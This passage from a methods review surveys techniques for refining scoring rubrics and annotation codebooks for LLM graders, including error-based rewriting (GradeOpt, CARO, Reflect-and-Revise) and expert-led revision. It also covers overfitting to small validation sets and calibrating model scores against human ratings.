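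Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, give an example from elementary-school science in which pupils explained how a peregrine falcon sees a pigeon. A complete answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two correct steps earns a 2, and one with none earns at most a 1. Using the original rubric, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored none of the level 2, 3 or 4 responses correctly. In 24 of its errors (53%), it gave a 1 to a response that should have received a 2, because it penalised missing steps instead of crediting the ones pupils included.

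All the responses that the model scored correctly were 0s and 1s, so their rationales could not have shown what a 2 looks like. Repeated sampling might have produced a few matched traces at level 2, but only in runs that departed from the model's usual reading of the rubric. The errors showed directly what was wrong with that reading.

Error-based methods also test each rewrite on labelled texts before adopting it, whereas the matched-trace procedure writes its codebook once.

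### Rewriting the rubric after every batch

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to essays in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they based their procedure on the pilot coding that human raters do. It needs a starting rubric, 100 scored essays for training and another 100 for validation.

1. The model scores the validation essays with the starting rubric, and the program records the QWK.
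2. The program draws 10 training essays. The model scores each one and writes a rationale.
3. The model receives the current rubric, the 10 essays, its rationales and scores, and the human scores. The prompt tells it to look for patterns in the rationales that led to correct or incorrect ratings, and then to propose a new rubric.
4. The model scores the validation essays with the new rubric. If the QWK is higher than the best so far, the new rubric replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it.
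5. Steps 2 to 4 run 10 times.

The batch includes essays that the model scored correctly, which show the model what the rubric should keep. But 10 essays is a small batch for a six-point scale. If the model scores half of them correctly, each rewrite depends on five errors, which may all be of different kinds.

Reflect-and-Revise is a simplified version of GEPA, a 2025 method for improving prompts. It keeps a single rubric, while GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, including some that are best on only part of the data.

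Harada and colleagues tested five models on two collections of essays. From ASAP, a public set of student essays, they used one essay question with scores from 1 to 6. TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English, labelled low, medium or high. Compared with the human-written rubric, the refined one raised QWK for four of the five models on ASAP, by up to 0.47, but for only two on TOEFL11, by up to 0.19. A three-level scale leaves fewer errors to learn from, which may explain the difference, though the paper does not establish this.

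They also varied the starting rubric. The simplest was one line asking for a rating on the scale based on the response's content. The table shows QWK on the test essays for one model, which the paper does not name.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified human | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
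| One line | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The refined one-line rubric gave the best result on both datasets. Refinement raised its result on ASAP from 0.17 to 0.48, so the scored essays supplied information the rubric lacked. A researcher with 200 scored essays and no rubric could therefore start by writing a single line. The human rubric worked poorly for this model even before refinement, since a simplified version of it did better on ASAP and the one-line rubric did nearly as well on TOEFL11.

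On TOEFL11, the human rubric's test QWK fell from 0.58 to 0.56 after revision. A drop of 0.02 could easily be chance, but the procedure accepts a rewrite only if validation QWK rises. Either the accepted rewrites suited the validation essays better than the test essays, or variation between scoring runs hid a small gain.

The refined rubrics put key evidence in bold, end with a summary table and contain explicit rules that assign a given score if the rater observes a given feature. These rules make them similar to anchored rubrics.

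### Adding rules to an expert's rubric

A year earlier, Chu, Shomer and colleagues (2024) introduced GradeOpt, a framework for grading short answers, in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*. GradeOpt adds a list of "adaptation rules" after the expert's question, key concept and rubric. It leaves the expert's text unchanged because even a small change might distort the intended scoring. GPT-4o scores the responses as grader, explains the errors and suggests remedies as reflector, and edits the list of rules as refiner.

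In one task, teachers interpreted a student's work on the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows. One teacher wrote that the proportions were equal because the situations had the same time and angle of the sun. The expert scored this answer 2. The grader scored it 1 because it cited no evidence from the student's work. The reflector proposed giving a 2 to any response that explains equal proportions and mentions the conditions behind them, even without such evidence. The refiner added this rule and quoted the teacher's answer as an example. The rule fits this case, but one response is little evidence for waiving the requirement to cite the student's work.

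GradeOpt searches more widely than Reflect-and-Revise. In each outer round, it scores 64 responses and passes the errors to the reflector in groups of eight. It keeps the four versions of the rules that do best on the validation set and stops early when they no longer improve. Half of each batch consists of hard cases, which it finds by searching for responses similar to those with high misconfidence. Misconfidence is high when the grader strongly preferred a wrong score to the right one.

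The printed formula for misconfidence would select the wrong cases. It divides the logarithm of the wrong score's probability by the logarithm of the right score's probability. If the wrong score has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the ratio is about 0.05. With the probabilities swapped, it is about 22, so the grader's most confident successes would rank highest. Dividing the probabilities themselves gives 9 and 0.11, which ranks confident errors highest, as intended.

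On eight questions for mathematics teachers, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.43 with the experts' guidelines alone and 0.68 with GradeOpt's rules. An earlier method that optimised prompts from errors reached 0.63.

### One confusion at a time

In March 2026 some of the same researchers argued that GradeOpt shows the model too many kinds of error at once. Their newer method, CARO, uses a confusion matrix, a table with one row per human score and one column per model score. Correct scores lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake, such as human 0s that the model scored as 1s.

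Chu and colleagues name two problems. Rule dilution occurs when a single rewrite has to address several kinds of error and becomes a vague compromise that fixes none of them. For example, if the model scored some responses in a batch too harshly and others too generously, a rule asking the grader to "consider the depth of understanding carefully" would not correct either error. Mode interference occurs when a rule that fixes one boundary between scores causes errors at another.

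To counter dilution, CARO diagnoses each cell separately. In every round, the program picks the four cells with the most errors. For each cell, it gives the model examples of that error, responses the model scored correctly but with low confidence, and the whole matrix. The model explains the confusion, proposes a rule and predicts whether the rule would cause errors elsewhere. A second prompt turns each diagnosis into rules, taking into account the other confusions being corrected.

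A third prompt merges all the rules into one list, ordered by the number of errors that led to each. In one batch of teachers' responses, 25 of the 42 errors were 0s that the model scored as 1s because it accepted vague remarks about "some understanding" as analysis. The merged list gave this confusion first priority and detailed rules. Less frequent confusions get one sentence each, and tie-breaking rules cover cases where two priorities lead to different scores.

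In the falcon task, a rule that corrected one scoring error introduced another. CARO first added a rule that one correct step is enough for a 2. By round 2, the number of 2s marked as 1s had fallen from 24 to 4, and the model scored 21 of the 2s correctly, but it now gave a 2 to nine responses that deserved a 1. A further rule required at least one identifiable step in the path of the light, so that a vague statement about seeing would not count. By round 4, these new errors had fallen to five, and the number of 2s marked as 1s was still 4. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55 over the whole process.

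The next table gives average kappa on test responses for three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini in every role.

| Dataset | Expert rubric only | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 yes-or-no categories | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics teachers, 8 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Average of the three | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

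Revising the codebook from scoring errors raises average kappa by 0.25. Separating the errors adds another 0.09 and reduces model calls per task from 40,000 to about 8,000.

A better model can help as much as a better rubric. On the same physics data, though perhaps with a different split, the 2024 experiments with GPT-4o gave an average kappa of 0.52 with the expert rubric alone and 0.66 with GradeOpt. Without optimisation, GPT-4o therefore came close to the 0.55 that CARO reached with the smaller model.

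Chu and colleagues also found that rules for a single cell produced the best final prompt in about 93% of cases, and the merged, prioritised list did so in the rest. They conclude that targeted fixes usually beat addressing everything together, even when the merged list has explicit priorities. With four cells under repair, however, each round produces four single-cell candidates and one merged candidate. Single-cell rules would therefore win 80% of the time if all five were equally good, which makes the 93% less striking. A winning prompt can also contain rules from earlier rounds.

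The evidence for mode interference in GradeOpt is even weaker. Its accuracy on a physics category fell from 0.55 to 0.51 in one run and from 0.63 to 0.59 in another. The paper attributes these drops to interference, but the test set has only about 50 responses, so each drop amounts to about two responses.

### High accuracy without agreement

When one label dominates, accuracy can make a revised codebook look far better than it is. In category 9 of the physics data, accuracy was 0.15 with the expert rubric, 0.27 with GradeOpt and 0.90 with CARO. Kappa was −0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, so all three agreed with the human graders only about as often as chance would predict.

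According to the 2024 paper's label counts, 243 of the 252 responses in this category have one label and nine have the other. A grader that gave every response the common label would have an accuracy of 0.96 and a kappa of 0. CARO's accuracy is lower, at 0.90, and its kappa is near zero because chance agreement is high when one label is so common. The same was true of the two raters who agreed on 90 of 100 summaries but never flagged the same one.

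Chu and colleagues interpret the rise in accuracy as a sign of improved discrimination, which kappa shows less clearly because the labels are imbalanced. For category 9, a simpler explanation is that the original rubric led the model to overuse the rare label, and the new rules made it choose the common one nearly every time. That removes many errors, but the grader still can't identify the nine responses that should get the rare label.

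### Guidelines, comments and reusable rules

Error-based revision adds less when the codebook is already thorough. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) revised guidelines that experts had written for marking diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts. They call their procedure moderation, after the stage of pilot coding when people clarify the guidelines. A model annotates 10 documents, and the program finds the most frequent type of disagreement with the human annotations. The model then compares these cases with ones it got right, writes a rule in the form "if, then, except", and adds it to the guidelines. These steps repeat until agreement stops improving.

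F1 measures agreement as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's annotations that are correct) and recall (the share of the human annotations that the model finds). On a set of 100 new abstracts about diseases, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short prompt, 0.73 with the experts' guidelines and 0.76 after moderation. Across three models and three datasets, moderation typically added 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on every dataset for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on some for GPT-5 and on none for DeepSeek.

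The first rule in the disease experiment dealt with general terms for conditions that appear in lists of symptoms. It cut missed mentions of these terms from seven to one, and five errors of another kind disappeared. It also led the model to mark some phrases that the human annotators had left unmarked. Kim and colleagues warn that 10 documents may be too few, since problems that are common in the wider collection may not occur in them.

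A score shows only that the model was wrong, while reviewers' comments often explain why people disagreed with it. Many organisations already have such comments in the margins of old drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) have a model infer a rubric from these comments and then predict what a reviewer would write about a passage. They separately prompt a model to compare each prediction with the real comment and revise the criteria that led to a mismatch.

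A language model scored the predictions from 0 to 10 on how well they captured the real comments. The average over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the rubric first inferred from the comments, and 4.78 after 10 rounds of refining that rubric from mismatches between the predictions and the real comments. It reached 4.93 when the refinement step also recorded which criteria had produced each prediction. Most of the gain therefore came from the initial rubric, and refinement with recorded criteria added 0.27.

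For six of the tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the resulting rubric with an existing expert one. Refinement raised recall, the coverage of the expert's criteria, by an average of 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered precision by 0.19, as the rubrics also picked up a few unwanted criteria. Only two of the nine tasks used naturally occurring comments. A model generated the comments for the other seven from existing rubrics, which probably makes the criteria easier to recover than from real reviewers' comments.

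These methods all produce a rubric or guideline for one task. Wang and colleagues instead revise the instructions for writing rubrics, which they call an assessment skill. The skill generates a rubric for a test question, a small model scores about 100 student responses with it, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, diagnoses the errors. GPT-5.4 may then change only the skill's general rules, such as how to treat vague phrasing, and may not mention the question's content. As in Reflect-and-Revise, they keep a change only if it raises QWK on a validation set.

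They tried three starting skills on each of 10 short-answer questions. The optimised skill beat its starting version in 27 of 30 cases, with a median relative gain of 31%. On nine of the 10 questions, at least one of the three optimised skills had the highest QWK of all the conditions, including an expert rubric and no rubric. That comparison favours the optimised skills because it sets the best of three against a single expert rubric. Individually, the three skills beat the expert rubric on eight, seven and six questions. The expert rubrics were a weak standard, since on four questions the model had a higher QWK with no rubric.

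One of the failures came from a rubric becoming more concrete than the quality it describes. Question 4 asks graders to judge how critical a stance the student takes, which is a matter of degree. Two of the starting skills tell the model to list key elements and count them, and both did worse after optimisation. With one of them, the model scored fewer 0s as 1s (down from 51 to 9) but more 1s as 0s (up from 11 to 82). The third was a single sentence with no such procedure, and it improved from 0.348 to 0.598.

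General rules also partly carry over to new questions. A skill optimised on one question outperformed the unoptimised skill on another question in 62% to 76% of cases. It matched a skill optimised directly for the new question in only 3% to 27% of cases, so a researcher who has scored responses to the new question should still optimise a skill on them.

### Errors that the codebook did not cause

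A model can disagree with the human score for reasons other than a defective codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit in which a researcher reads five to ten documents for each common type of error and assigns that type to one of four causes. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake. If the rule supports the model's label, or similar documents have different human labels, the human label is in doubt. If the rule is incomplete or ambiguous and clearer wording would settle the case, the codebook is defective. If settling the case would take a new criterion, the question is about the concept itself. The researcher revises the codebook only when it is defective and the same problem recurs in most of the documents reviewed.

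Reflect-and-Revise, GradeOpt and CARO have no such step. They treat every disagreement as a reason to consider new wording, so a few careless human scores can lead to a new rule. But some human labels depend on conventions that nobody wrote down, and scoring errors can help recover them. Tai and Li cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for summit outcomes. After repeated training, the original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

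The audit has worked in two tests, one on that codebook and one on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In both, the revisions reduced the targeted errors in documents not used in the revision.

A rewrite can also improve the correlation between a model's ratings and human ones without making the rated quality any clearer. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a method that tunes a rubric block by block to increase this correlation. The optimised text includes a "default high" instruction, which affects how severely the model rates but doesn't define what makes a response good, so an expert choosing which rules to keep might well reject it.

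Prompt optimisers may learn less from individual errors than their designers assume. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. If the model had been learning from its errors, the wrong answers should have lowered its accuracy, but they found no significant drop. They think the prompts improved mainly through general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not concluding that the answer is unknown.

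The tests could have missed moderate effects, and their tasks differ from rating. A model can solve an arithmetic problem without being told the answer, but it can't work out that one correct step earns a 2 and not a 1, because that is a convention. Human scores therefore probably matter more for a rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that clarifying rubrics without human labels could raise agreement among models but did not raise their agreement with people. Running Reflect-and-Revise with shuffled human scores would directly test whether the real scores matter.

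### Fitting the rubric to the validation sample

All the automatic methods for revising scoring rubrics try many rewrites and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Some of that success is luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much. Suppose no candidate is really better than the original. If n is the number of validation texts, k the number of candidates, and σ the standard deviation across texts of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's, then the best candidate will appear to gain about

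(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k).

The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. A researcher needs four times as many labelled texts to halve it.

Suppose each rewrite changes whether the score is correct for a quarter of the texts, fixing as many scores as it spoils. Then σ is 0.5, and the best of 10 useless rewrites would appear to raise accuracy by the following amounts.

| Validation texts | Apparent gain in accuracy |
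|---|---|
| 25 | 21 points |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 250 | 7 points |

GradeOpt and CARO set aside a tenth of their data for validation, or about 25 responses per task. Reflect-and-Revise used 100 essays, and the assessment skills used roughly 200 to 270 responses. The formula is a rough guide and tends to overstate the effect. For a GEPA run with 100 validation items and nine candidates, it gives 3.8 points, whereas simulations by Giummarra and colleagues gave a median of 2.6. The formula also assumes that the overall result is an average over texts, which is not true of kappa or QWK.

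This GEPA run raised the validation score by 1.3 points, well within the range of luck, and its prompt did 0.8 points worse than the original on new questions. In another experiment, a method called SkillOpt raised a validation score from 0.620 to 0.776, but performance on new questions fell by 3.2 points. Larger gains can be real. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised the validation score by 6 points, more than luck would usually produce, and the gain carried over to the test set.

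Other experiments show the same pattern. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 points on test data. Three of the twelve prompts that improved on validation data lost accuracy on test data. A very small sample may not separate good prompts from bad ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by more than eight points on 120 new ones.

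A prompt can still overfit when it is tuned on several hundred items. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating prompt on 540 labelled items. On 108 new items, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt. The prompt may have been fitted to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the first sample, which would explain why only DeepSeek got worse.

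Rare labels make selection even harder. In category 9 of the physics data, a validation set of 25 responses contains on average one with the rare label. The model's score for that one response can then determine whether a rewrite raises kappa.

Researchers who report results on the data they used to choose the prompt will overstate the prompt's quality. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this holds even though the model's weights never change, because the bias comes from choosing the prompt. Tai and Li avoid this bias by deciding on all their revisions, and their order, before they look at the results on held-out documents.

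A separate test set still comes from the same collection as the other responses, and a revised codebook may do less well on responses collected elsewhere. Chu and colleagues collected more than 1,300 responses to each of two GradeOpt questions from new teachers across the United States. The table shows kappa on the original test responses and on the new ones.

| Question and responses | Expert guidelines | With GradeOpt's rules | Gain |
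|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, original | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Question 1, new teachers | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Question 2, original | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Question 2, new teachers | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The new responses to question 1 were harder to grade under either set of guidelines, but the benefit of the added rules also shrank by more than half on both questions. Rules that quote particular teachers' answers are likely to help less when other teachers phrase their answers differently. Revising the guidelines further using 100 labelled responses from the new group raised kappa on question 1 from 0.52 to 0.64.

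## Letting experts decide which rules to add

Automatic revision adds a rule if it raises agreement with human scores. A third group of researchers objects that agreement can't determine what a codebook ought to measure, and wants subject experts to decide which rules to add.

### When the concept is undecided

Nursing students at Vanderbilt University wrote reflections after simulated patient care, and researchers coded whether each reflection was about interpreting information to validate a care plan. One student mentioned being "stressed with med calc", meaning calculating medication doses. The codebook didn't specify whether mentioning the calculation was enough or the student had to describe the thinking behind it.

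The first rule counts students who bring up checking a plan, and the second counts students who explain how they checked it. Both rules are clear, and raters who all followed the same one could agree perfectly, so agreement figures could not show which rule suited the project. Li, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Using RE-LLM Coding Uncertainty to Resolve Codebook Ambiguities*, chose the first because their project was about what students reflect on, not how deeply.

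Codebooks are often vague because nobody has decided exactly what the concept includes. When a model clarifies the wording, it can settle that question without the researcher noticing. For example, the refined complexity codebook counts an ambitious story as complex even if it doesn't succeed. Two teams could have different models rewrite the same codebook, both report better agreement, and publish findings about different concepts under the same name.

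### Criteria drift

Experts may not know in advance what they want either. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine programmers to grade a language model's attempts to extract named entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered many of them only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs failed this requirement, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

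Grading also exposed a disagreement about a criterion everyone had accepted, that the output should contain no hashtags. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. The software wrote the same check for both, but that check matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. However, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that such changes are overfitting to particular outputs. The relaxed proper-noun rule could be a more sensible standard, or the participants may just have got used to the model's mistakes.

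Larger projects run into the same problem. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a model label about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluated software projects. F1 was at least 0.74 for all six codes in testing, but when the researchers audited 60 positive labels per code, they found that 8% to 54% were wrong. In some of the mislabeled emails, members were debating whether a criterion should count, and the model mistook this for applying the criterion to a project. The researchers had to decide how to treat these emails. They wrote instructions for a second model to reject such labels, along with other misreadings. This raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.25.

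Later work suggests that people revise their criteria less if they start from criteria based on the data. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system in which a model compares texts in pairs and derives scoring criteria from its reasons for preferring one to the other. In a preliminary study without this feature, 12 users discovered their criteria gradually. When eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law used Attune, five added one or two criteria and five deleted between one and three, but the experts rarely returned to the list after first checking it. Each expert worked for only 35 to 40 minutes, though, and most of their later actions were adjustments to how the system assigned scores, so some of the drift may have moved from the criteria to the scoring.

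Raters' standards can also rise when the criteria stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among votes from the same network address. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

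A codebook built from old labels may preserve a standard that raters no longer hold. This would show up in MSE but might not show up in Kendall's tau. One remedy is to have people rejudge a fixed set of items in each period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models that had not changed to correct each model's results, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Drafting rules for edge cases

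Reading a whole collection to find the cases a codebook doesn't cover is slow. *Co-DETECT* (Xiong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a system that finds these cases and drafts rules for them, but an expert decides which rules to add.

1. The expert supplies a draft codebook and 500 to 1,000 texts.
2. GPT-4.1 labels each text and states its confidence. If its confidence is low, it describes what makes the case difficult and suggests how to handle it.
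3. The system converts these descriptions to vectors and clusters them, much as Zhang and colleagues cluster critiques. It keeps each cluster to between 10 and 20 cases, because larger clusters led to invented details and very small ones to rules that were too specific.
4. DeepSeek-R1 writes a general description and a rule for each cluster, then merges those that overlap.
5. The expert edits the rules and chooses which to add. GPT-4.1 labels the texts again with the new codebook, and the process can repeat.

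In their example, a post is hate speech if it contains an assault on human dignity, a call for violence, or vulgarity. GPT-4.1 was only 60% confident about the post "Always happens when you beat a leftist, always," because "beat" could refer to violence or to winning a debate. The system grouped cases like this with insults aimed at political groups. It then proposed that a post targeting a group without protected status, such as a political group, is not hate speech unless it contains explicit slurs against a protected group.

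An expert should hesitate before accepting this rule. It doesn't help a rater decide what "beat" means, and it separates protected from unprotected groups, which the definition doesn't do. Read literally, it would exempt a direct call to attack leftists, although the definition counts calls for violence. A researcher who studies attacks on ethnic minorities might want a narrower version, but one who studies political intimidation would lose much of the relevant material.

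Ten users tried the system on their own data. Five had co-authored the paper but had not used the workflow before. Nine thought the system could help them find new edge cases, but four worried that it missed some. Three users checked 41 texts against the description of each text's cluster and found that it fitted 33.

One round of revision raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 0.21 to 0.25 on hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 on negative emotions. On positive emotions, F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.33, mainly because the original codebook had led the model to miss nearly all of them. The results don't include a codebook with all the drafted rules added unchecked, so they don't show how much the expert's selection contributed.

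The method can't find cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that experts may rely too heavily on the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives some support to that warning. In its experiment with 350 crowdworkers, showing workers a model's suggested labels didn't make them faster, but it did make them more confident.

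### Using disagreement among models

Li and colleagues found the "med calc" problem with CLARIFY, a workflow that looks for disagreement among several models instead of relying on one model's confidence. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each code every reflection 10 times and flag any decision they are unsure of. A confident yes counts as 1 and a confident no as 0, while an uncertain yes counts as 0.7 and an uncertain no as 0.3. If p is the average over all runs and models, the entropy is

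−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 when the models all confidently agree and 1 when p is 0.5. For the "med calc" reflection, the three models averaged 0.79, 0.09 and 0.30, so their mean, p, is 0.39 and the entropy is 0.97. The paper reports 0.99, which is the result if a human label of 1 counts as a fourth vote.

In each round, the researchers review the six of 36 reflections with the highest entropy. The models' written reasons help them find the codebook passage that caused the high entropy. After they added the rule that any reflection on validating a plan counts, whether it describes actions, feelings or lessons, the models' averages for "med calc" rose to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.91. Later rounds addressed wording the models had applied too broadly. For example, "I maintained aseptic technique" doesn't count because it describes only carrying out a procedure, but "I had to reglove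 to avoid contamination" counts because it shows that the student was checking.

Krippendorff's alpha among the three models and the human label rose from 0.64 to 0.85 over three rounds. On 24 held-out reflections, it was 0.74 with the original codebook and 0.94 with the final one. The gain is large but comes from a small sample and only one of the project's 14 codes. Looking for disagreement among models can also miss problems, since the models may all misread a passage in the same way.

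Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, built an agent that refines rubrics by asking the user questions. Its *Rubric Refinement* explains that people can often recognise a behaviour such as cheating without being able to define it. The user describes the behaviour in a sentence. The agent then reads a sample of transcripts, proposes a rubric with a decision procedure, points out edge cases and asks how to treat them. It revises the rubric after each reply until the user is satisfied or the agent is confident that the rubric is clear. Users can also give the agent cases where they disagreed with the rubric's results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main workflow, and now has a model draft an analysis plan that the user reviews and edits.

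### Research assistants and climate pessimism

In many social science projects, research assistants do the coding, and they may not share the expert's idea of the concept. The system in *AnnotateThis* (2025) helps them write instructions for GPT-4o-mini. It shows them the model's labels, explanations and consistency across runs, and they revise their instructions in response.

In two user studies, participants wrote instructions for detecting pessimism about climate change mitigation in social media posts. The second study gave them more expert guidance and less room for their own interpretation than the first. Revising the instructions raised accuracy by 0.137 and F1 by 0.106 in the first study, and by 0.185 and 0.108 in the second. These gains were probably measured against the participants' own labels, since the results for agreement with experts are separate.

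Without the extra guidance, the participants' own agreement with the experts fell slightly (by 0.020 in accuracy and 0.034 in F1). With it, their agreement rose slightly (by 0.036 and 0.019), and the model's agreement with the experts rose by 0.117 in accuracy and 0.082 in F1. So a person can teach a model their interpretation of a concept while that interpretation moves further from the one the project needs.

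In the second study, the participants' prompts also scored 0.234 higher in accuracy and 0.147 higher in F1 than those from Automatic Prompt Engineer, which has a language model propose and test instructions. These margins are large, but the participants had expert guidance. Unless the automatic method received the same guidance, some of the difference comes from the experts' knowledge rather than from who wrote the prompts.

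### The cost of expert time

Advocates of automation reply that experts are too scarce to review every rule, and that human labels already reflect the experts' judgement. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe each matched trace as produced jointly by human and model.

This reply works if the labels cover the difficult cases and treat them consistently. In the falcon task, for example, the scores alone showed that one correct step earns a 2, so nobody had to ask an expert. But labels can't settle a question that the raters never faced or that they answered in different ways. Zhang and colleagues drop the texts on which raters disagreed most. HANNA's raters were also crowdworkers, so its labels contain little expert judgement.

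*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using experts' time. Two education researchers had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. He, Zhou and colleagues had six models apply the codebook's first version to 6,595 new utterances, then used the utterances on which the models disagreed to revise it. The table shows how often the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other utterances.

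| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Model revises it alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed cases and give reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300, including annotation | 57.8% |

Without expert input, the model's revisions did not help, which supports the view that it can only guess where a boundary should be. Having experts edit the revisions, which is close to what Co-DETECT asks them to do, barely helped. The best codebook came from experts who judged individual cases without seeing any model's answer, and a model then turned their reasons into rules. Having experts answer questions was less effective and more tiring for them, though both gave it the top rating for raising distinctions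 they had not considered.

The few hours in the table came after six months of work on the same data, so experts new to a project might do less well. The experts also labelled the disputed cases after the other two tasks, and their answers led to changes in 24 labels, compared with 12 in the editing task. He and colleagues add that a faster process may leave experts with a poorer understanding of their data.

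It is practical to ask each expert to write reasons for 60 disputed cases, since each takes just under three minutes. At that rate, explaining all 19,008 scores in HANNA would take about 890 hours. Zhang and colleagues propose a less laborious compromise, "select-and-validate", which they have not tested. A person rates a text, a model writes several reasoning traces that lead to that rating, and the person picks the one closest to their own reasoning.

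Because the rating comes first, the model's traces can't influence it. They could still influence the explanation, since a rater might choose the most fluent trace or adopt a reason that hadn't occurred to them. Letting raters reject all the traces would help. It would also help to have some raters write down their reasons before they see any traces, to show how often the trace they pick matches what they wrote.

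## Fixing the rubric and calibrating the scores

Expert reasons and automatic rewrites both help if the codebook's wording causes the model's errors. A fourth group of researchers thinks it matters more that a model interprets the rubric from scratch for each text and uses the scale differently from people. They would therefore keep one version of the rubric and calibrate the scores.

### The case against more rewording

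The best evidence for this view comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models scored 977 Brazilian students' essays three times each, using the same instructions and rubric. The models' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 7.8%.

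Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same problem when they compared 33 configurations of LLM raters with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A score of 7 or above on the nine-point scale meant a response was usable without edits. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses usable, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 3.23 points lower on average and rated only 3.0% usable. A model can score too low even if it ranks responses perfectly. If it gives five summaries scores of 1 to 5 and a worker gives them 5 to 9 in the same order, the worker has rated three of them usable and the model has rated none usable.

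Models also avoid the ends of the scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The scale runs from 1 to 6, and 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. It is hard to word a rubric so that a model gives more 6s to the right essays, but a mapping fitted to human scores can stretch the model's scores directly.

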